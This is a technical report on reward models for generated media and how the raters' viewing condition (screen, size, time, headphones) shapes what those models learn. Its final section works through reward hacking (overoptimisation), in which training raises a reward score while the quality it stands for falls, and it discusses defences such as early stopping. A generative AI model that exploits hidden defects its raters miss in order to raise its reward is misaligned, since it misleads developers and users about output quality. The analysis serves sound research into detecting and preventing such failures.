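# Which Viewing Condition Should Reward Models for Generated Media Aim At?

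## What does a reward model for generated media learn, and where does the viewing condition enter?

A reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how much people will like an output. Developers of image, video, speech and music generators use reward models in place of human raters because a training run can require far more judgments than a panel could supply in time. The method comes from work on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare outputs, a model learns to predict their comparisons, and developers then train the generator to raise the predicted score.

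The circumstances in which people look or listen can matter a good deal for pictures and sound, though they probably matter little for written text. Someone scrolling on a phone may miss a sixth finger that anyone would spot on a large monitor, and a faint hiss behind a synthetic voice can be inaudible through a phone speaker but obvious in studio headphones. These circumstances make up the viewing condition: the screen or speaker, the size, the distance, the time, the attention, and the freedom to zoom or replay. Everyone whose judgments go into a reward model looked or listened under some viewing condition, and the developers could have chosen a different one. Which one they should choose depends partly on what the model does with the judgments.

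### From choices to a score

Collecting preferences usually starts with a prompt, the text that tells a generator what to make. A person sees two outputs from the same prompt together on a screen and picks one. Many teams prefer this to asking for marks out of ten because they think people find it easier to choose between two pictures than to judge one. Others have raters rank a larger batch, then split the ranking into pairs. Ranking four pictures gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

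To turn choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. Each competitor i has a strength p_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, ranked four image generators in just this way. A reward model has to score pictures that nobody has compared yet, so a neural network takes the place of the list of strengths. It takes in a picture and its prompt and puts out a score r. Setting p equal to e^r gives

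P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Equal scores predict an even split. If x leads by 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose x, and if x leads by 2, it predicts 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty, which is −log P(winner preferred) summed over all pairs. The penalty on a pair is smallest when the predicted share equals the actual share of raters who chose x, so the gap between two scores reflects how raters split.

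Three image reward models come up repeatedly in this report, and all of them use this formula. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the penalty as written above. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes its penalty as a divergence between predicted and actual choices, and a short derivation in the supplement to its successor, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), shows that the two penalties are the same. The HPSv3 network also outputs a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number, which reduces the effect of careless or disputed labels.

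Developers use the score in two ways. The first is to generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 candidates per prompt, and human judges preferred the selected picture to the same generator's unassisted output in 73% of comparisons. The second is to train the generator on the score, which takes more computation at the start but then yields better pictures on the first try. Xu and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Their method ran the generator to a randomly chosen point in the last quarter of its 40 steps, predicted the finished picture from there, scored it, and adjusted the generator's weights to raise the score. The tuned generator beat the untuned one in 58% of comparisons. Another training method, described in the *HPSv3* supplement, has the generator make several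 pictures and then makes it more likely to produce pictures like those that scored above the group's average.

None of these procedures involves people once the reward model exists. If the raters never noticed a certain kind of flaw, nothing trains the reward model to penalize it or the generator to avoid it.

### The missing variable

Write R(x, c) for how much people like output x when they see or hear it in condition c. For raters who all work in condition c, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the difference R(x, c) − R(y, c). Suppose now that a share q(c) of the judgments comes from each condition and that nobody records which. The share of raters who choose x over y in the pooled data is then

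P(x preferred to y) = Σ q(c) · 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, c) − R(y, c))),

with the sum running over conditions. The network sees only x and y, so the best it can do is to match this pooled share. When the differences are modest the curve is close to a straight line, and the score that the network learns comes out as

r(x) ≈ Σ q(c) · R(x, c),

up to a constant. It is an average over whatever conditions the raters happened to use, weighted by how often they happened to use them. With large differences the model averages choice shares instead of scores, which flattens the extremes, and there may be no single set of scores that fits every pair exactly. Collecting more data of the same sort does not help. A million further judgments would give a sharper estimate of the same average.

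Wu and colleagues make a similar point about people and count it as a strength. Their model learns the average preference of many raters, and on their test set it agreed with human choices 83.3% of the time, while one person agreed with another 78.1% of the time. Averaging over people makes sense when they differ in taste, because their individual quirks cancel out. Averaging over viewing conditions is harder to defend this way, because a rater who missed the sixth finger and a rater who saw it may have the same taste.

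### How raters look and listen in practice

The fastest collection of votes happens on phones. Rapidata places its tasks inside other firms' mobile apps, and for its 2024 study, *Finding the Subjective Truth*, it gathered more than two million votes on 4,512 images from 144,292 people in 145 countries. In the paper, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen report that a session held up to three comparisons and lasted 12.5 seconds on average, so a comparison in a full session took about four seconds, including reading. The software imposed a five-second wait on anyone who answered faster than a set minimum, and test questions with obvious answers caught people who weren't paying attention. These checks filter out random tapping, but the remaining votes still come from a short look at two pictures on a small screen rather than a close inspection.

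According to VentureBeat, users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush can spend a few seconds on these feedback tasks instead of watching an advert. The company's founder, Jason Corkill, says 50 to 60% choose the feedback. The network reaches between 15 and 20 million people. Some clients' training software requests human answers while it runs and applies them at once, instead of waiting for a finished data set. The article also reports that the voice company Rime uses the service to test synthetic speech, so the listening conditions presumably include phone speakers, cheap earphones and noisy trains.

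The 2024 study also contains a hint that attention matters even when the device stays the same. Some questions asked people which image they preferred, and others asked which was more plausible and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things". Flux.1 came first on both, but Stable Diffusion 3 rose from last on preference to second on plausibility, while DALL-E 3 fell from second to last. Part of the shift may come from how people understood "plausible", since a fantasy scene can be flawless and still impossible. Still, the raters had the same kind of device and about the same few seconds for both questions, and the order changed when the question had them look for mistakes.

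The raters for ImageReward were contractors from a professional annotation company who followed a long written guide. They first rated each picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity. They then ticked any faults they found from a list that included malformed bodies, repeated objects and blur, and they marked body problems on 21% of images. Finally, they ranked the four to nine pictures for the prompt, and the system rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings. Filling in a fault list for every picture makes a rater look more closely than a casual viewer would, whatever the screen, so Xu and colleagues built a good deal of scrutiny into their scores, though they never described it as a viewing condition.

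HPSv2 used rankings that 57 contractors, none with special training in art, made between March and June 2023. They were instructed to weigh general and personal aesthetic appeal, and to rank an attractive, faithful picture above a badly distorted or blurry one even if the second matched the prompt better. This rule heavily penalizes defects, but only those the rater notices, and how many they notice depends on the screen. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how image resolution affects preferences, and say it could matter more as generated images get larger.

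The HPSv2 network is also limited by its input size of 224 by 224 pixels. A 512 by 512 picture has to shrink to about a fifth of its pixels before scoring. A rater may mark a picture down for a small flaw seen at full size, but the flaw may be lost when the picture shrinks. Changing how raters view pictures would not be enough to teach such a model to detect flaws missing from its input.

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, then had 9 to 19 people judge each pair. The instructions in the *HPSv3* supplement ask raters to consider fineness of detail along with artistry and aesthetics, and to disregard image size. On the two example pairs for which the supplement gives timings, raters averaged 9.56 and 5.74 seconds. Times on the second pair ranged from under one second to more than 22, so raters given the same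 pair and instructions spent very different amounts of time on it. These timings may not carry over exactly to preference judgments, because the examples describe the task as telling real pictures from synthetic ones, while the instructions ask raters to choose a favourite.

Two later steps make the viewing condition even less clear. First, the team trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. Raters are likely to disagree when only half of them notice a flaw, so this filter may well remove many of the pairs whose order depends on how closely people look. Second, the team pooled its data with other collections. Of about 1.5 million training pairs, 43% came from its own comparisons, 23% from Pick-a-Pic (choices by users of a web application), 16% from HPSv2's data, 8% from ImageReward's, and 10% from users of the Midjourney image generator, who had picked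 favourites among their own results on the chat service Discord. These percentages are the weights q(c) in the formula above. The team chose them for variety and accuracy, and nobody appears to have considered what they imply about how people look at pictures.

In *CSFlow*, Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026) make a rare attempt to specify the screen. They asked 49 volunteers to compare pictures at 512 by 512 pixels on a laptop or larger screen, and controlled nothing else about the viewing. An earlier round had removed any pair in which a participant marked either picture as visibly faulty, leaving 126 of 381 pairs. Participants preferred the new method's pictures in 65% of 393 judgments. That figure therefore concerns texture and realism among pictures without obvious errors, and does not measure how people would trade beauty against an error such as a missing leg.

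CSFlow shows what happens when a viewing condition is an explicit part of a generator's mathematics, although it is not a reward model. The method directs a generator's effort towards the scales of detail that the human eye picks up best, so it depends on how large a pixel looks to the viewer. Galinska and colleagues assumed a laptop at 50 centimetres, with a picture about six centimetres wide. Under that assumption, the last fifth of the generation process, where the finest detail forms, gets a weight of 0.23 against an average of 1. If the viewer sits at half the distance, the weight rises to 0.53. They acknowledge that the weights need recalibrating for other screens.

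Papers that use judgments bought from a service tend to report less about viewing conditions. Ahn, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correction Training for Diffusion Models*, tested their method on Rapidata with 80 prompts and ten judgments per prompt. They report the question wording and the filters for language and age, but omit the device, displayed size and viewing time. They used the judgments for evaluation, not to train a reward model, but if a reward model were trained on such judgments, the same viewing details would be unknown.

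| Source | Screen | Viewing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Mobile device, size not given | 12.5 seconds per session of up to three comparisons |
| Xu and colleagues | Not given | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues | Not given | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues | Not given | Two example pairs only |
| Galinska and colleagues | Laptop or larger | Not given |
| Ahn and colleagues | Not given | Not given |

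### Two targets and two pictures

A developer can choose a target condition instead of accepting whatever average the raters produce. The target condition is the viewing condition, or weighted set of conditions, in which the reward model is meant to predict people's judgments. Most of the disagreement is between two targets. A deployment-matched target copies how people will ordinarily see or hear the media. A scrutiny target makes defects as easy to notice as practical, with a large screen or good headphones, plenty of time, and permission to zoom and replay.

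A target matched to deployment can still involve careful viewing, and for a cinema advertisement or a printed poster it may come close to scrutiny. Collecting judgments on phones does not automatically match the viewing condition of a phone feed. Someone who answers a question to skip an advert sees two pictures at once, each smaller than it would be alone, and has a reason to compare them that someone scrolling past does not.

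A small example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the choice. Picture A is striking and has an appeal of 1.0, but it contains a defect of severity 3, say a hand that merges into a cup. Picture B is plainer, with an appeal of 0.6 and no defect. Visibility is the chance that a viewer notices a given defect in a given condition. Taking severity as the loss of value to a viewer who does notice, the average value of a picture is

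value = appeal − visibility × severity.

| Condition | Visibility of the defect | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone feed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |
| Full screen | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Zoom | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 | B |

The two pictures and people's tastes stay the same in every row. A model that targets the feed ranks A first, and a model that targets zoomed inspection ranks B first. The merged hand is a hidden defect relative to the feed because people usually miss it there but notice it in a closer viewing condition. The order flips when visibility passes 0.13, which is not far above the value in the feed.

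The margins also differ. By the Bradley-Terry formula, only 7 in 100 raters choose A under zoom, while its lead of 0.1 in the feed means that 52 or 53 in 100 do, so feed raters are nearly indifferent. But a program that keeps the higher-scoring picture uses only the order of the scores, so with accurate feed scores it keeps A every time.

The example holds appeal and severity fixed and changes only visibility. With real pictures, appeal may change too, since fine texture may add to it on a large screen but not on a small one, and how far judgments shift between conditions has to be measured. But even this simple example shows the problem with mixing viewing conditions without recording them. Suppose most raters scroll through a feed and a few open the pictures full-screen. The averaged score puts B ahead if those few make up more than one rater in twelve, and A ahead if they make up less.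 A developer who has not recorded the viewing condition cannot tell which of the two has happened.

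## How much do judgments change with the way media are seen or heard?

In the example, the merged hand had a visibility of 0.1 in a phone feed and 1.0 under zoom, but both numbers were invented. Measured values are scarce because few researchers have shown people the same generated pictures under two viewing conditions and asked which pictures they prefer. Most of the evidence comes from engineering studies in which people rate ordinary photographs, video and speech, and from experiments in which people try to tell generated media from real media.

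Many of these studies report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It is easier to judge as a share of pairs that swap places. If the scores follow a bell curve and ρ is the rank correlation, that share is

arccos(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π.

A correlation of 0.97 means that about 7 in 100 pairs of items switch order, and 0.93 means about 11. These conversions are approximate because real scores only roughly follow a bell curve.

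### Size and distance

In *KonX*, Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues (2022) measured how size affected quality ratings of 420 photographs from Flickr and Pixabay. They prepared each photograph at widths of 2048, 1024 and 512 pixels. Eighteen freelancers with a background in photography or graphic design, who had passed tests of their ability to spot defects, rated every version twice on a scale from 1 to 100. The freelancers used screens larger than 14 inches, and the software showed each image pixel on exactly one screen pixel, so the narrower versions also looked smaller. The researchers told them to ignore size when judging quality.

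The photographs' ratings still changed with size. The rank correlation between ratings of two versions was 0.97 when their widths differed by a factor of two, and 0.93 when they differed by a factor of four. Shrinking helped photographs of medium quality most, while bad ones looked bad at every size.

Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels. This hides noise, slight blur and compression marks, so a damaged picture can look better. An excellent picture can look worse, because shrinking also removes fine detail that people like, such as individual hairs or the weave of a fabric.

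Moving away from the screen does much the same, because the eye responds to how many pixels fall within each degree of the visual field. Hammou, Krasula and colleagues, in *Comparison of metrics for predicting image and video quality*, calculate this number as

pixels per degree = π · rows / (360 · arctan(h / 2d)),

where *rows* is the number of pixel rows on the display, *h* its height and *d* the viewer's distance from it. A 47-inch Full HD television has 1080 rows, and from the recommended distance of three screen heights the result is 57. A 6.3-inch phone at 40 centimetres gives 116. A flaw one pixel wide therefore looks about half as wide on the phone. Bringing the phone to 20 centimetres, or zooming in to twice the size, would roughly cancel the difference.

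Hammou and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that distance makes distortions less damaging but also lowers the rating of undamaged pictures and video. In the formula from the earlier example, a closer look raises both the appeal of a picture and the visibility of its defects. This spreads the scores out, because good pictures get better while flawed ones get worse. That fits another result from *KonX*, in which the freelancers agreed with each other more at larger sizes. Wiedemann and colleagues think this is probably because the best and worst photographs differed more at those sizes. For video on phones, *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026) similarly found that perceived quality falls as the screen gets larger. But Hammou and colleagues also cite an experiment on compressed pictures in which distance hid the damage in most of them, made no difference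 to some, and had the opposite effect on others.

Image size can affect software's quality scores much more than people's. Wiedemann and colleagues trained one quality predictor on pictures 512 pixels wide. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of the Flickr photographs at that width, but only 0.76 for the same photographs at 2048 pixels. The study didn't include reward models, but one trained on small pictures could have the same weakness.

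The defects in these studies are mostly blur, noise and compression artifacts. A sixth finger is much bigger than a speck of noise, so it should stay visible when the image is shrunk further, but people will notice it only if they look at the hand. Viewing time and attention therefore probably matter more for such errors than image size does.

### Time

Timed tests of generated images go back to *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for how real generated pictures look. People saw real and generated faces for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds and judged which were fake. The flashes got shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, until they settled near the shortest time in which that person could still tell. For small face pictures, this threshold was 439 milliseconds for the best generator, StyleGAN, and 364 for the next best. The two weakest tied at 100,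 because people recognized their faces as fake even in the shortest flash. An untimed version put the generators in the same order and also separated the weakest two, with error rates of 50.7%, 40.3%, 10.0% and 3.8%. Less than half a second of viewing was therefore nearly as good as unlimited time for ranking whole generators.

In a far larger test, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), 50,444 people on a public website gave 749,828 answers about whether images were real or generated. The main part of the experiment used 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. After a participant's first five images, the website set the display time at random to one, five, ten or 20 seconds, or no limit. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at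 five, 80% at ten and 82% at 20. Accuracy on real photographs also began at 72%, but levelled off at about 77% from five seconds.

People's accuracy was below chance on 43% of the generated images when they viewed them for one second, and on 17% when they had 20 seconds or no time limit. Kamali and colleagues describe these images both as "below random chance" and as "consistent with random guessing". The second description is more plausible, since accuracy is unlikely to be below 50% on 43% of the images when the average is 72%.

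Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. At one second, people called 28% of the real photographs generated, though these contained nothing to find. Suppose that people who notice nothing wrong with a generated image call it generated just as often. Then

visibility = (share of generated images called generated − share of real ones called generated) / (1 − share of real ones called generated).

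This gives an average visibility of 0.61 at one second and about 0.77 at 20 seconds. Some single images changed much more. In Kamali and colleagues' study, 27% of people identified one image correctly at one second and 70% at 20, so its visibility rose from about zero to about 0.6. Two others went from 38% to 65% and from 44% to 82%. Most people misjudged all three images at one second but judged them correctly at 20. In the earlier example, a visibility of 0.13 was enough to reverse the order of the two pictures.

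Extra viewing time helps more with some types of error than with others. Kamali and colleagues distinguish five types. They looked for these in the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of people had identified as generated, and used a language model to sort 34,675 comments in which participants explained their suspicions. An image or comment could involve more than one type.

| Type | Example | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
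| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomical | An extra finger, an overlong neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, cinematic lighting | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

Functional errors were the most common type in these harder images, yet only about a fifth of comments mentioned them. This comparison is rough because the comments also covered easier images, but the timing data show a similar pattern. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional errors and by 11% on those with anatomical or stylistic errors. People look at faces and hands first, and a strap or a racket string is rarely the subject of the picture. Functional errors are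 therefore the most likely to be hidden defects when the target condition is a short look.

The size of the time effect may not carry over to other images. Kamali and colleagues chose 450 images from more than 3,000, keeping those that didn't look generated at first glance, and left out of the analysis any image that more than 90% of people got right. Both steps favour images with errors that take time to find. The images also came from generators released in 2022 and 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes with hands.

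Evidence on newer generators is weaker. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic of several attempts at each prompt. The 165 participants got 54% right and spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image. Fast answers were close to chance, slower ones were more often correct, and accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. However, people chose how long to look, so the more careful ones may have been both slower and better at the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment by Högemann and colleagues (2025) in which detection fell substantially for more advanced generators. Nobody appears to have repeated the randomized display times with a generator from 2026, so it isn't clear whether looking longer helps more or less now than it did in 2024.

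### Phone or computer

Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 to sort 20 portraits each into real and generated. The generated portraits came from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Overall accuracy was 85%, and people on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than people on phones. Accuracy fell with age on both devices, by 0.61 points per year on phones and 0.23 on computers. For people 40 years apart in age, that is a difference of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers.

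People who reported more frequent exposure to AI in everyday life also did better, with a rank correlation of 0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers.

Participants chose their own device, so the gap may partly reflect who chose a computer. Only 334 people did, and few of them were older. Kim and Kim did not control screen size, brightness, viewing distance or distraction. The portraits were only 512 pixels wide, so a large monitor could show little extra detail, and the gap could well be wider with larger pictures.

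The generator affected people's accuracy more than the device did. On phones, people correctly identified 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits, compared with 83% and 92% on computers. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were therefore more convincing on both devices, by almost the same margin.

*Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (Sinno and Bovik, 2018) found that ratings change little between one fairly large screen and another. In the study, 4,776 online workers rated ten-second videos from a set of 585. Ratings from two groups of devices, all laptops or desktop monitors, had a rank correlation of 0.97, and their averages differed by about one point. Sinno and Bovik excluded phones and tablets because they couldn't control how mobile browsers loaded and scaled the videos, so their result doesn't conflict with Kim and Kim's.

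Sinno and Bovik also compared people who sat less than 15 inches from the screen, between 15 and 30 inches, and further away. The correlations between these groups ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Age made a bigger difference, with a correlation of 0.79 between participants under 20 and those over 40. They suggest that younger people may have sharper eyesight or higher expectations. A panel's age can affect ratings as much as its equipment does, and in Kim and Kim's data the two interact.

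### Loudspeaker or headphones

In a MUSHRA test, a standard method for comparing audio quality, listeners rate several versions of the same recording on one scale. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor one called the anchor. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) used the method on 40 speech recordings that four codecs, two of them neural networks, had compressed and rebuilt. In-house experts rated the results in a quiet room on wired headphones, while workers on the online platforms Prolific and MTurk rated them wherever they were.

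The linear correlation with the experts' scores was 0.95 for Prolific and about 0.90 for MTurk. The rank correlations were slightly lower, at 0.91 and 0.89. All three groups ranked the four codecs in the same order, but MTurk workers' scores deviated from the experts', especially for codecs of medium quality. When Lechler and colleagues repeated the online tests months later, each platform's results closely matched its earlier ones, so the deviation was not random noise.

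This is good evidence that a screened crowd can rank codecs, but it is little help in judging the effect of equipment, because the experts had better training as well as better listening conditions. The online workers had to pass a hearing test, and Lechler and colleagues dropped anyone who too often rated the anchor above the original. That is sensible quality control, but it also removes some of the people with poor speakers, noisy rooms or poor concentration, whose ratings would show how ordinary listening affects judgments.

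In *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (Naderi and Möller, 2020), 19 people took the same listening test with a loudspeaker, their own headphones and laboratory headphones, both in silence and with simulated street noise. They heard pairs of recordings of the same speech, one with very faint hiss and one with more, and picked the better one. The difference shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after a mistake. To tell the recordings apart, people needed an average difference of 12.4 decibels on the loudspeaker, 10.1 on the laboratory headphones and 9.3 on their own. The stronger hiss therefore had to be about twice as powerful on the loudspeaker as on their own headphones for people to notice the difference. Street noise had a smaller effect, raising the average difference needed from 9.9 to 11.3 decibels.

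Naderi and Möller then gave a short version of this test to MTurk workers, who also rated 12 kinds of degraded speech. On the strictest version, the ratings of workers who passed had a linear correlation of 0.98 with laboratory ratings, compared with 0.92 for those who failed. Workers who failed rated noisy speech higher and very quiet speech lower than those who passed. This is unusually direct evidence that a defect lowers people's ratings less when they can't hear it, although some workers may have failed through carelessness. *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2018) also reports that ratings made in simulated noise were closer to laboratory results when people wore in-ear headphones.

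All of this evidence concerns hiss, compression and other damage to recorded speech. Direct comparisons of phone speakers with headphones for generated speech or music are very hard to find and may not exist. *Vocal effort modeling in neural TTS* (2022) collected ratings of synthetic speech from 33 people on headphones and 35 on loudspeakers, but pooled the two groups in its analysis. Other studies fix the listening condition or leave it to the listener. For *UniSonate* (2026), a generator of speech, music and sound effects, 20 volunteers listened on monitoring headphones in a sound-isolated room. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), listeners were asked to use headphones in a quiet place "if possible".

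Research on fake voices has the same gap. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews 12 papers on how well people recognize them. It lists the participant, the speaker, the spoken content and the synthesis method as factors that might affect accuracy, but not the playback device. Reporting may improve, since *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends that researchers report the playback device and how they matched loudness for every listening test.

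### Why rankings hold while single items flip

Most of the correlations so far are above 0.9, yet some images that fooled most people under one viewing condition fooled few under another. The table shows how many pairs swap places at each correlation.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Pairs that swap places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video: two random halves of the same raters (Sinno and Bovik) | 0.98 | 5 in 100 |
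| Video: laptop and desktop monitor (Sinno and Bovik) | 0.97 | 7 in 100 |
| Photographs: widths in a ratio of 2 to 1 (Wiedemann and colleagues) | 0.97 | 7 in 100 |
| Photographs: widths in a ratio of 4 to 1 (Wiedemann and colleagues) | 0.93 | 11 in 100 |
| Speech: experts and Prolific (Lechler and colleagues) | 0.91 | 13 in 100 |
| Speech: experts and MTurk (Lechler and colleagues) | 0.89 | 14 in 100 |

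The random halves have the same mix of devices and distances, and each has about a hundred opinions per video, but noise alone makes them order 5 pairs in 100 differently. The difference between the laptop and the monitor adds very little to that.

A change of condition can also move scores a long way with little change in their ranking. If shrinking raises the scores of all middling photographs by about the same amount, few of them swap places. A hidden defect, once visible, lowers the score of only the picture that has it, but a few such pictures among hundreds barely affect the correlation.

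The correlation also depends on how varied the items are. Let V be the variance in quality that shows up in both conditions, and S the variance of whatever is peculiar to one condition, including noise. If S is the same in both, the correlation is

V / (V + S).

A correlation of 0.93 means S is about 7.5% of V. In a set of pictures whose quality varies half as widely, V is a quarter as large, S is the same, and the correlation drops to about 0.77. The share of pairs that swap places rises from about one in nine to more than one in five, even though people's sensitivity to the viewing condition hasn't changed.

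The *KonX* data show a similar effect, though in the agreement between a predictor and people rather than between two sizes. At the same image size, one predictor's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.95 for the Flickr photographs, which ranged widely in quality, but only 0.45 for the Pixabay photographs, which were nearly all good. A reward model usually chooses between outputs from the same prompt, and often from the same generator, so its choices probably resemble the Pixabay set more than the Flickr one. High correlations over mixed samples therefore support using a quick or small view to rank generators, but they are much weaker evidence that such a view is reliable for choosing between two good pictures.

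### Spotting a fake and choosing a favourite

The experiments on time and on phones asked people to identify generated images, but a reward model has to predict what people like. Waxy skin and cinematic lighting are signs that an image is generated, yet many people find them attractive. Asking people to identify generated images also makes them look for faults, as the change in order between preference and plausibility in Rapidata's 2024 votes suggested. Some of their answers also reflect suspicion. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), which analysed 1,768 listeners and 138 methods of faking speech, found that people were less accurate on real recordings than on most kinds of fake. Detection data are best read as a rough guide to whether people can notice that something is off, because they don't show how much it would bother them.

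Eye tracking shows more directly how people choose. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people who each made 60 choices between two generated images. They sat about 60 centimetres from a 24-inch monitor and had no time limit. A choice took 11 seconds on average, of which people spent 2.3 seconds looking at the image they chose and 2.1 at the other. Much of the rest presumably went on reading the prompt. People divided their attention evenly between the images for most of each trial, then in the final second shifted towards the one they were about to choose.

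Two seconds per image falls in the range where accuracy in Kamali and colleagues' experiment was still rising quickly. The comparison is loose, because Papadopoulos and colleagues had removed pairs with severe errors and did not examine whether people looked at the errors that remained. Even so, people did not look for long despite having a large screen and unlimited time, so developers who want close inspection will probably have to ask for it.

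## What happens when a generator is trained on quick judgments?

Quick and careful judgments mostly agree, at least over a varied set of pictures. Whether the cheaper quick ones are good enough for training depends on how strongly the training optimizes for them. A small disagreement does little harm when a program only picks the highest-scoring of a generator's ordinary outputs, but it can grow much larger when training changes the generator to raise its score.

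### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures for one prompt. Each picture has a quick score, from people who glance at it, and a careful score, from people who inspect it. Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the generator's average. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so each follows a bell curve and pictures with a quick score of q have an average careful score of ρq. This example uses ρ = 0.93, the *KonX* figure for photographs whose widths differed by a factor of four.

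The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If a program keeps the picture with the best quick score out of 1,000, and quick and careful scores have a correlation of 0.93, that picture's careful score averages 0.93 × 3.24 = 3.01. Selecting by careful score would have given 3.24, so the quick method loses 7% of the possible gain. With a million pictures the figures are 4.52 and 4.86, and the loss is still 7%. If the pictures are more alike and the correlation is only 0.77, the best of 1,000 by quick score averages 2.50 on the careful score, and the loss is 23%.

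In all these cases, selecting harder by quick score also improves the careful score. Training on the quick score can do the same for a while. *DiT-Air* (2025) tuned its image generators on HPSv2's score, using the 2,000 prompts on which they had scored lowest. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures, so *DiT-Air* stopped training early. The tuned generators matched the prompts better and made fewer structural artefacts (errors in the shape or arrangement of things).

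### How training reaches the exceptions

A correlation describes the pictures that a generator already makes, but training changes which pictures it makes. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual goal of such training as maximising

average score − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator).

The KL term measures how far the new generator's outputs have moved from the original's, and β sets how strongly training resists that movement. The solution to this problem is well known. Writing k for 1/β and r(x) for the score of picture x, the new probability of x is

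p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · e^(k · r(x)).

Each extra point of score multiplies a picture's probability by e^k relative to the others, so a very rare kind of picture can become common if it scores well and k is large.

Suppose, for example, that one picture in 100,000 has a striking, tangled pose and an extra limb. These pictures average 3 from people who glance at them and −5 from people who inspect them. All other pictures follow the bell curves above with a correlation of 0.93, and the flawed pictures' scores vary in the same way around their own averages. Suppose also that the reward model predicts quick judgments perfectly.

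| Strength of training (k) | Share of flawed pictures | Average quick score | Average careful score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.22 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 62% | 5.86 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 97% | 7.91 | −0.20 |

Up to a strength of 2, the results are almost the same as if the flawed pictures did not exist. The careful score peaks at about 3, and at 5 it is lower than before training, even though the quick score is at its highest yet. A check of the original generator would almost certainly have missed the problem, because the flawed pictures are too rare to affect the correlation and 99 out of 100 samples of 1,000 pictures would contain none.

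This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which training keeps raising the reward score while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. By that definition, people who only glance would find nothing wrong in the example, because they like the new pictures better. Collecting more of their votes and retraining the reward model would not help, since the new votes would also favour the flawed pictures.

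Early stopping has the same weakness. The best place to stop in the table is at about 3, but the quick score doesn't show this. *DiT-Air* used early stopping because some high-scoring pictures were visibly poor. When defects are hidden, somebody has to inspect the pictures more closely than the raters did to know when to stop.

A training run by Ba and colleagues shows how late the damage can appear. They trained a generator only on the score from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. After 200 steps that score had risen 3.4%, while two measures of human preference had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps it had risen 7.3%, and the other two had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. All these numbers come from software, so they don't show what people would have noticed. But Ba and colleagues also report that images from early in such a collapse differ only slightly from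 normal ones, and that training is hard to rescue once the damage is obvious. To catch it earlier, they have a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, check for the first signs of collapse. If it finds any, they drop the reward responsible and go back to an earlier version of the generator.

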